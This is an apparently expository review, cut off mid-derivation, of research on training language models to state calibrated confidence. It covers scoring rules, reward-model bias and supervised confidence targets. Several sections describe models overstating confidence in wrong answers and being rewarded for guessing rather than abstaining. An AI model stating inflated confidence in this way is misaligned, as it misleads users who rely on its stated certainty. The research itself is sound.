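# Training language models to state calibrated confidence, and the limits of answer consistency

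## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

A language model's confidence in an answer is its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. This confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so calibrated confidence would help readers who can't check an answer decide how far to trust it. Since 2022, researchers have trained models to state calibrated confidence, either by comparing the model's confidence with known answers or, in place of known answers, by using how often the model agrees with itself when it answers the same question repeatedly. Most of the experiments use open models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not apply to the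 largest models.

### Where a confidence estimate comes from

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model can take the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Reasoning models also write out working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, and the trace varies between runs too.

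The most direct source of a model's confidence is its own text. A model asked "What is 17 × 24?" might answer 408 and then write "Confidence: 90%" or "fairly sure". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) called this verbalised probability in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, and most later papers call it verbalised confidence. It takes a single generation and no access to the model's internals, an advantage that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) stress in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

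Another way to estimate the model's confidence is to sample the question ten times and ignore any confidence it states. If seven of the ten runs end in 408, the agreement rate is 0.7. This takes ten generations instead of one, and it measures how often the model repeats an answer, which may not match how often the answer is right.

The remaining option is to measure confidence from inside the model. The probability of the tokens "408" is easy to read, but it doesn't quite measure how likely the model considers the answer to be right. Lin and colleagues observe that token probabilities express uncertainty over wordings, so each paraphrase of a claim can have a low probability even if the model's outputs all make the same claim. After a reasoning trace, the probability can instead be too high, because the trace has usually reached 408 already and 408 is then almost certain to come next, whether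 or not the working was sound. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided the paraphrase problem by showing the model a proposed answer with the options "True" and "False" and reading the probability of "True", which they call P(True). Other researchers bypass the output and train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to the next token) to predict whether the answer is right.

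### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The same tests apply to a number from any of these sources. Write $C$ for the confidence attached to an answer and $Z$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

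No finite test can check this at every value of $c$, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare two averages in each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between those averages, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average confidence. Because binning methods vary, small differences in ECE between papers mean little. For example, Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with the same number of predictions in each.

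The Brier score needs no bins. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote about weather forecasts, for the United States Weather Bureau. In the form that papers on language models use, the score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to rank right answers above wrong ones, and the usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

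$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged.

These measures can disagree. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, giving confidence 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and confidence 0.6 to the other 50, of which 30 are right. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so ECE is 0. For the Brier score, each answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, while each answer at 0.6 adds 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong. The total is 16.5, or 0.165 per answer. For AUROC, there are 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 900 pairs and the two tie in 825. Counting each tie as half gives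 (900 + 412.5) / 1,875 = 0.70.

The table adds two models that give the same answers but state different confidence. One states 0.75, its overall accuracy, for every answer. The other still gives the two groups different confidence levels, but both are too high.

| Confidence attached to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
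| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.230 | 0.70 |

The flat 0.75 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. The inflated numbers do help with that, but they mislead anyone who takes them at face value. Only the Brier score separates all three rows, because it reflects both faults. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) treats this as a general property of a family of scores, which split into a reliability part (calibration) and a resolution part (how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy). The flat forecast scores 0.1875. Separating the groups lowers the score by 0.0225, and inflating the numbers then raises it by about 0.065.

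Real confidence scores fail in both of these ways. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested several on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model they had trained to answer questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, where an answer may require facts from two paragraphs. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. A linear probe had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. Their Brier scores were 0.36 and 0.24, respectively. The model was right on 63% of the questions, so assigning every answer a confidence of 1.0 would score 0.37, and assigning every answer 0.63 would score 0.233. The token probabilities therefore did about as well as always claiming certainty, and the probe did no better than always giving the base rate.

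### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score is also strictly proper, which makes it suitable for training. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. They write scores as rewards to maximise, while papers on language models often write them as losses to minimise, which changes only the sign.

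For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let $p$ be the true probability that the answer is right and $q$ the stated confidence. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(q - Z)^2 = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2$$
$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}\,(q - Z)^2} = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on $q$, and the first is zero only at $q = p$. The squaring is essential because the absolute difference between confidence and outcome would give an expected loss of $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$, a straight line in $q$, which is lowest at one end. A model trained on that score would learn to exaggerate. With a 60% chance of being right, it would do best by claiming 100%, which has an expected loss of 0.40, against 0.48 for an honest 60%.

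Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, with loss $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. A wrong answer at full confidence has infinite loss, whereas the Brier score's loss is at most 1. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgement Open evaluates its participants with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

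ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as Lin and colleagues note of the binned measure they use. The flat 0.75 in the table has the best possible ECE even though it assigns every question the same confidence. Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar problem with the climatological forecast in meteorology, which for the maximum temperature in Seattle on July 4 might be a smoothed version of the local record for that date. This forecast is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, meaning that it isn't concentrated on a narrow range of outcomes. A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that training has taught a model anything about individual answers.

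### The probability of an answer that is already fixed

All of this assumes a true probability $p$ that an answer is correct, but once the answer exists, its objective probability of being correct is either 0 or 1. For example, 408 is the right answer to 17 × 24, and any other number is wrong. Damani and colleagues make this point in a footnote, adding that a predictor with limited information or limited computation can still be uncertain.

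The probability therefore depends on what information the predictor has. For the 100 answers above, a predictor that cannot tell the two groups apart should assign 0.75 to every answer. One that can tell them apart should assign 0.9 to answers in one group and 0.6 to answers in the other, and one that can check every answer should assign 1 to the right ones and 0 to the wrong ones. All three are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier scores are 0.1875, 0.165 and 0. Better information improves discrimination and leaves calibration unchanged. This also fits the frequentist reading of confidence in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), in which a confidence of 0.45 means being right 45 times in 100 on average. Here, the average is over answers that look alike to the predictor.

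A model's confidence in an answer is easy to confuse with its success rate on the question, which is 0.7 if it answers correctly in seven samples out of ten. The success rate depends on both the question and the model, and it is the best available confidence before the model answers. Afterwards, a predictor that can read the answer and the working may do better by giving high confidence to the seven correct samples and low confidence to the three wrong ones. The success rate can also make a model look more capable than it is. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", which a model that picks integers at random would get right about three times in four.

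### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate texts supplied by the trainer. It adjusts the model's parameters so that each token of a text becomes more probable given the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as a per-token update. To train a model to state its confidence this way, the trainer must decide the right number for each example and add it at the end.

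In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses instead of copying text. A reward function scores each finished response, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. For reasoning models, the standard reward is 1 if an automatic check finds the final answer right and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A plainer name is correctness-only reinforcement learning, since confidence does not affect the reward.

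A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, because on an easy question nearly every response earns it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind many of the experiments on confidence, deals with this by comparing responses to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and gives each response an advantage:

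$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

If one of four responses is right and three are wrong, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every token of the right response more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO on questions that are too easy or too hard. A reward that also depends on confidence partly avoids this problem, because four right answers with different confidence values no longer earn the same reward.

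### The first experiments

Lin and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to show a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with supervised learning on elementary arithmetic problems. They considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but chose fine-tuning partly because OpenAI's interface made it easier. Ulmer and colleagues, who count 53 relevant publications since 2022, credit that paper and one by Mielke and colleagues from the same year with spurring interest in the topic. Mielke and colleagues used a separate predictor to estimate confidence, then used that estimate to control how confident the model's wording sounded.

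Two months after Lin's paper, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published a broader study of models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the models assigned to the letters were well calibrated, and calibration improved with model size. But replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. The study also tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and was usually near 50%. With 20 examples, it became reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it assessed one of them also helped, more on short-answer tasks than on code or maths problems with long solutions.

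Their other experiment trained a model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. They also tried having the model write the probability as a percentage, but saw no major gain in early experiments and instead used an extra output attached to the network. On held-out questions from the same trivia set, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated.

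The predictor trained only on trivia transferred unevenly to other tasks. On arithmetic, its ranking mostly carried over but its calibration did not. It had an AUROC of 0.928 and a Brier score of 0.194, and adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, even the ranking transferred poorly, with an AUROC of 0.606.

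Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. In a quick side experiment, they tested versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of human preferences. These versions appeared very poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations, which suggested that the training had mostly sharpened the probabilities without changing their order. The result did not surprise them, since this kind of training tends to push a model's predictions toward whatever earns the most reward. They warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature setting could fix.

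## Why models overstate their confidence without calibration training

In their quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found distorted token probabilities after training on human preferences. The confidence models state in their text is also usually too high, partly because of two features of ordinary training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model tends to give higher scores to responses that claim more confidence. In correctness-only reinforcement learning, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a justified answer, so the model gets no feedback on how sure it should have been.

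### Reward models that favour high confidence

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has chosen one and rejected the other. Write $R(x, y)$ for the score it gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - R(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. The language model then trains on these scores, typically with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The loss contains no term for whether an answer is right, so any feature of the text that goes along with human approval can raise the score.

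Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor responses that state high confidence. They took pairs of chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and appended a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). In two tests, the paired responses were identical except for the score, and the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether it was a chosen or a rejected response. In another test, the rejected response got the high score and the chosen response the low one, and the reward models picked the rejected response much more often than they did without scores.

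It is less clear how much of this bias the language model picks up. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but their results are mixed. When Llama3-8B answered without writing out its reasoning, PPO lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on four of six datasets. For Mistral-7B, PPO raised ECE on five of six, by less than 0.02 each. A likely reason for the small effect is that the PPO prompts did not ask for confidence, so the reward model seldom scored responses that stated it.

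The effect was larger when Leng and colleagues added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the biased reward model. Llama3-8B then had an accuracy of 10.5%, an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of 0.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A model with that accuracy would have exactly the same ECE and AUROC if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer.

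They proposed two remedies, neither of which needs known answers. PPO-M retrains the reward model. It makes four versions of each pair, attaching a high score $h$ and a low score $l$ to both the chosen and the rejected response, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(y_{\text{chosen}}, h) - R(y_{\text{chosen}}, l)\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(R(y_{\text{rejected}}, l) - R(y_{\text{rejected}}, h)\bigr)$$

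Each difference compares the same response with two different confidence scores, so the reward model can reduce the loss only by using the score. It learns to give higher rewards to good responses with high confidence and bad responses with low confidence.

PPO-C keeps the old reward model and corrects its output. It removes the confidence statement from the response, scores what remains to get $\hat r$, and compares that with $\Delta r$, a running average of past rewards. With $s$ as the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward used for training is

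$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta r)(s - 0.5), \qquad w = 2$$

Suppose the running average is 1.0. A response that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if it states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. A response that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 if it states 90% confidence and 0.9 if it states 10%. Stating high confidence therefore raises the reward for responses that score above the average and lowers it for those that score below.

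The table gives the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, again without written working.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

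Both remedies cut ECE without reducing accuracy, but AUROC stayed at or below its starting value. The stated confidence moved closer to the model's overall accuracy but became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Part of the reason may be that neither method uses a proper scoring rule. The PPO-C reward is linear in $s$, like the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, so the best report is always 1 for a response above the average and 0 for one below it. PPO-M trains the reward model on which of two scores to prefer, but not on what number would be right. Both methods also rely on the preferences of the reward model or human raters instead of correctness, and either can prefer a persuasive wrong answer.

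### Rewards that pay for guessing

Reasoning models get much of their training from automatic checks of the final answer, which can't be swayed by confident wording. But these checks reward guessing, a problem that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes in benchmarks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the model has only a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a stranger's birthday. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

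A model that admits uncertainty will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point rubric that may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a fabrication.

Their solution is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score from answering is

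$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A penalty of 1 point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will remain unanswerable even for better models with web search. They also compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Although o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstains and makes far fewer errors. The comparison illustrates how scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the usual metric penalises abstaining, so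 benchmark incentives alone don't determine how a model behaves.

The same argument applies to correctness-only reinforcement learning, because the reward has the same form. But the argument concerns the choice between answering and abstaining, not the confidence the model states. Because the reward ignores stated confidence, this training does not systematically raise or lower it. The training can, however, leave an existing tendency toward high confidence uncorrected while encouraging the model to attempt questions it would otherwise have declined, where high confidence is least justified.

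Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found evidence of the second effect. Models trained to reason, by imitating reasoning traces or by reinforcement learning, said "I don't know" significantly less often on factual benchmarks. But on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, the same training improved the calibration of their stated confidence.

### The range of confidence that models state

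Wang and colleagues measured the confidence that three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, stated before any calibration training. They sampled ten responses to each question in DeepScaleR-Train, a set of maths problems. In all three models, fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and most of the rest clustered on a few high values. The researchers call this distribution the confidence prior. It hampers later reinforcement learning because training can only reward confidence values that the model produces.

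Models also state high confidence in wrong answers outside maths, and larger models do this too. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 72% of a sample of TriviaQA trivia questions correctly, but put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence bands, around 85% and 95%.

Commercial models also overstate their confidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They were well calibrated on knowledge-retrieval tasks but poorly calibrated on tasks that need expert knowledge, such as graduate-level science. Mei and colleagues point out that high accuracy can mask overconfidence, since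 constant high confidence then looks calibrated. They also tried other prompts, such as requesting a confidence at each step or five guesses, and found that changing the prompt made much less difference than it does for models without reasoning training.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

If a model states about 95% confidence whatever the question, anything that raises its accuracy toward 95% will also lower its ECE, even if the model has become no better at judging which of its answers are correct. A fair test of whether reasoning improves calibration therefore has to hold accuracy roughly constant.

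Yoon and colleagues included trivia questions, where written reasoning adds little accuracy. They compared six reasoning versions of four 32-billion-parameter models with the non-reasoning versions. Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence, and then chose one of ten bands from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Across six datasets, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. For example, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart on NonambigQA, another set of factual questions (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64), so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement.

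To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, they edited traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model state its confidence again. The results on TriviaQA were:

| Reasoning trace | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.76 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.84 |
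| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.73 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.69 |

When a trace kept only the steps supporting the final answer, ECE was about as bad as with no trace, even though accuracy hardly changed. The passage in which the model explicitly assessed its confidence mattered much less. Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident, but it then gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and these two values separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original spread did. The stated confidence therefore depends heavily on whether the text before it mentions other possibilities.

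Models without reasoning training benefited too. When GLM-4-32B was given three example traces from R1-Distill to imitate, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, while its accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. But when Yoon and colleagues extended reasoning models' finished traces by appending "Wait," calibration did not consistently improve.

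Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort between low, medium and high, and found that models became more overconfident with more reasoning, especially on questions they got wrong. This seems to conflict with the finding of Yoon and colleagues, but they mostly compare reasoning with little or no reasoning of the same kind, while Mei and colleagues compare more reasoning with less. Both results could hold if considering alternatives improves calibration at first and further reasoning mainly produces arguments for an answer the model has already chosen. The greater overconfidence on wrong answers may also reflect a change in which questions the models get wrong. If extra reasoning corrects low-confidence mistakes, the remaining mistakes will have higher average confidence even if no individual answer has become more confident.

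Mei and colleagues also tried a second pass, in which a model read the first reasoning trace and judged how likely the answer was to be right. More critical prompts for this pass improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues that longer reasoning can induce overconfidence, but its data give little support for this. The main experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions under four instructions, which ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. Overconfidence halved, from 49 percentage points with no reasoning to 24.5 with the most. Almost all of the change came from accuracy, which rose from 46% to 74%, while average confidence stayed above 95%. Only 42% of all the responses in the study were usable, and an uncertain model may be less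 likely to give a usable number.

The paper bases its case for drift on ECE, which it reports as 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with light reasoning and 0.015 with the most reasoning. These figures can't come from the same responses as the gaps, because ECE uses absolute gaps and so can't be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and average accuracy, which was 0.49 with no reasoning.

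Zeng and colleagues measured reasoning length without varying it, and found that models tend to state higher confidence after shorter reasoning. This could be because easier questions need less reasoning, so the finding doesn't show how reasoning for longer on a given question would affect the model's confidence.

### Frontier models

Kalai and colleagues (2026) measured overconfidence in more recent frontier models through abstention, without asking them to state a numerical confidence. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told each model how much credit it would get for abstaining. Giving an abstention 75% of the credit for a right answer is equivalent to a penalty of 3 points per error, and giving it 90% is equivalent to a penalty of 9.

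The models abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough. At both of these levels, all four had negative scores on the penalty scale, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that the share of attempted answers that were right was below the stated threshold, which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

This test shows the direction of the error but gives no ECE or AUROC. A model could also fail it by handling the scoring rule badly, even if it would state a sensible probability when asked. SimpleQA covers only short factual questions, and the models ran with default settings, so the results don't rank the models. Kalai and colleagues then had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the question stated the scoring rule, this check improved every model's score at every penalty above zero.

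## Supervised training on confidence targets

Supervised fine-tuning can show a model what confidence it should have stated, which preference training and correctness-only reinforcement learning don't do. The trainer collects the model's own answers to questions with known solutions and marks each one right or wrong. The trainer then uses the marks to derive a target confidence for each answer, and trains the model to write that target. The loss usually covers only the confidence, so the model doesn't also learn to imitate its own mistakes. The hard part is choosing the target, because each mark is either 1 or 0 and the true probability that an answer is correct is unknown.

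### Accuracy on similar questions

Lin and colleagues set each confidence target to GPT-3's accuracy on a group of similar questions. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of arithmetic task, split further by number of digits and number format. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each sub-task in the training set. If it got 19% of them right, all 100 answers were labelled "Confidence: 19%", including the right ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce poor labels. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications.

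The training questions involved addition or subtraction and had one right answer each. One test set, Multi-answer, had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208. GPT-3 did much better on these, with a median accuracy of 65% against 21% on the training tasks. The other test set, Multiply-divide, was somewhat harder than the training tasks. In the table below, the constant is the single confidence value that scored best on the training set. ECE uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

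| Source of confidence | Multi-answer Brier | Multi-answer ECE | Multiply-divide Brier | Multiply-divide ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage written after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Same constant for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

On Multi-answer, the fine-tuned model clearly beat the constant baseline, though it was underconfident because its training questions were harder. On Multiply-divide, it had about the same Brier score as the baseline but more than twice the ECE. The model also seemed able to write only percentages that had appeared in its training text. When Lin and colleagues trained on Multiply-divide instead, where targets above 50% were rare, ECE on Multi-answer rose to 0.407.

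They also checked whether GPT-3 had only learned that big numbers are hard. A simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format had a Brier score of 0.297 on Multi-answer, almost as good as the 0.290 of a GPT-3 version trained to express confidence with five code words. On Multiply-divide, that GPT-3 version did much better than the statistical model, scoring 0.127 against 0.177. Surface features could therefore explain most of the result on Multi-answer but not on Multiply-divide.

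### Question-level and answer-level targets

The model's success rate on each question is a finer target than its accuracy on a sub-task. Suppose a model attempts a question ten times and gets it right six times. A question-level target assigns 60% confidence to all ten attempts. This teaches the model how hard it finds the question, but can't teach it to tell the right attempts from the wrong ones. An answer-level target assigns 100% to the six right attempts and 0% to the four wrong ones, so the model can learn what distinguishes them.

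For example, five of the attempts might include a check of the result, and four of those might be right, while only two of the five without a check are right. The best forecast is 0.8 for the checked attempts and 0.4 for the others, which has a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for stating 0.6 every time. But training toward the question-level target of 0.6 would penalise the better forecast, because 0.8 and 0.4 are both 0.2 away from it.

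Lin and colleagues saw this effect with their sub-task targets. After about 2,700 training examples, the model's stated confidence kept moving closer to the targets, but its squared error against the actual marks levelled off or rose. They stopped training at that point.

The drawback of answer-level targets is noise. If the true success rate is 0.6, a target of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one misses it by 0.4 or 0.6, while the share of right answers among ten attempts typically misses by about 0.15. Trainers can also mix the two kinds of target, as the reinforcement learning method DCPO does. In this example, an equal mix would give right attempts a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3.

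### Confidence before and after reasoning

The success rate is the best available confidence before the model answers, so question-level targets suit confidence stated before reasoning. Answer-level targets suit confidence stated afterwards, when the model can also use its working and its answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to state confidence at both points on maths problems with numerical answers. The target before reasoning was the success rate over 32 attempts, and the target afterwards was the mark of the individual answer. The study used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, but the choice of target is the same.

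To test the pairing, they also trained models with the two targets swapped. The table shows the ECE of the confidence stated after the answer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Test set | 7B, matched | 7B, swapped | 30B, matched | 30B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
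| TriviaQA | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

The matched targets gave a lower ECE in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is too small to matter, especially since Finlay and colleagues used the maths test questions to choose which checkpoint of each model to report. The large gaps at 30 billion parameters may come partly from the training schedule. The matched model trained for 100 steps on the question-level target alone and 400 on the full objective. According to the paper, the swapped version trained for 400 steps on the question-level target alone and 100 on the full objective.

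Other results from the same paper are less favourable to answer-level targets. In two of the comparison methods, the model states a single confidence after its answer. One method trains on question-level targets and the other on answer-level targets. The question-level version had the higher AUROC in seven of eight comparisons, including 0.87 against 0.81 for the 30B model on TriviaQA. This can happen because AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a model can score well just by recognising which questions are hard. Answer-level targets are better for distinguishing between different answers to the same question, which AUROC barely tests here.

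Reasoning did give the models useful information about their answers. Before reasoning, the 7B model's average confidence on the maths problems was 79% when it went on to answer correctly and 63% when it didn't. After answering, the averages were 84% and 55%. For the 30B model, the gap between the two averages grew from 2 percentage points to 22.

However, confidence stated before reasoning transferred badly. On SimpleQA, the 30B model's initial confidence averaged about 88%, but it answered only 5% of the questions correctly. The success rates in its training data came from maths problems, and it had apparently not learned to recognise factual questions it couldn't answer.

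### A proper loss for written confidence

Answer-level targets cause another problem in ordinary fine-tuning. The usual cross-entropy loss trains a model to reproduce the token frequencies in its training text. If the model can't distinguish the ten attempts above, it learns to write "100%" with probability 0.6 and "0%" with probability 0.4. It never learns to write "60%", and greedy decoding would give "100%" every time.

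Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this by changing the loss. Their method has the model answer a question once and then reads the probability it assigns to each confidence level from 0 to $N$, where $N$ is 100 or 9. Write $q_i$ for the probability of level $i$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the levels sum to 1, and $z$ for the mark. The tokenised Brier loss is

$$\ell(\mathbf{q}, z) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(z - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

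This is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its confidence from those probabilities. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected loss is

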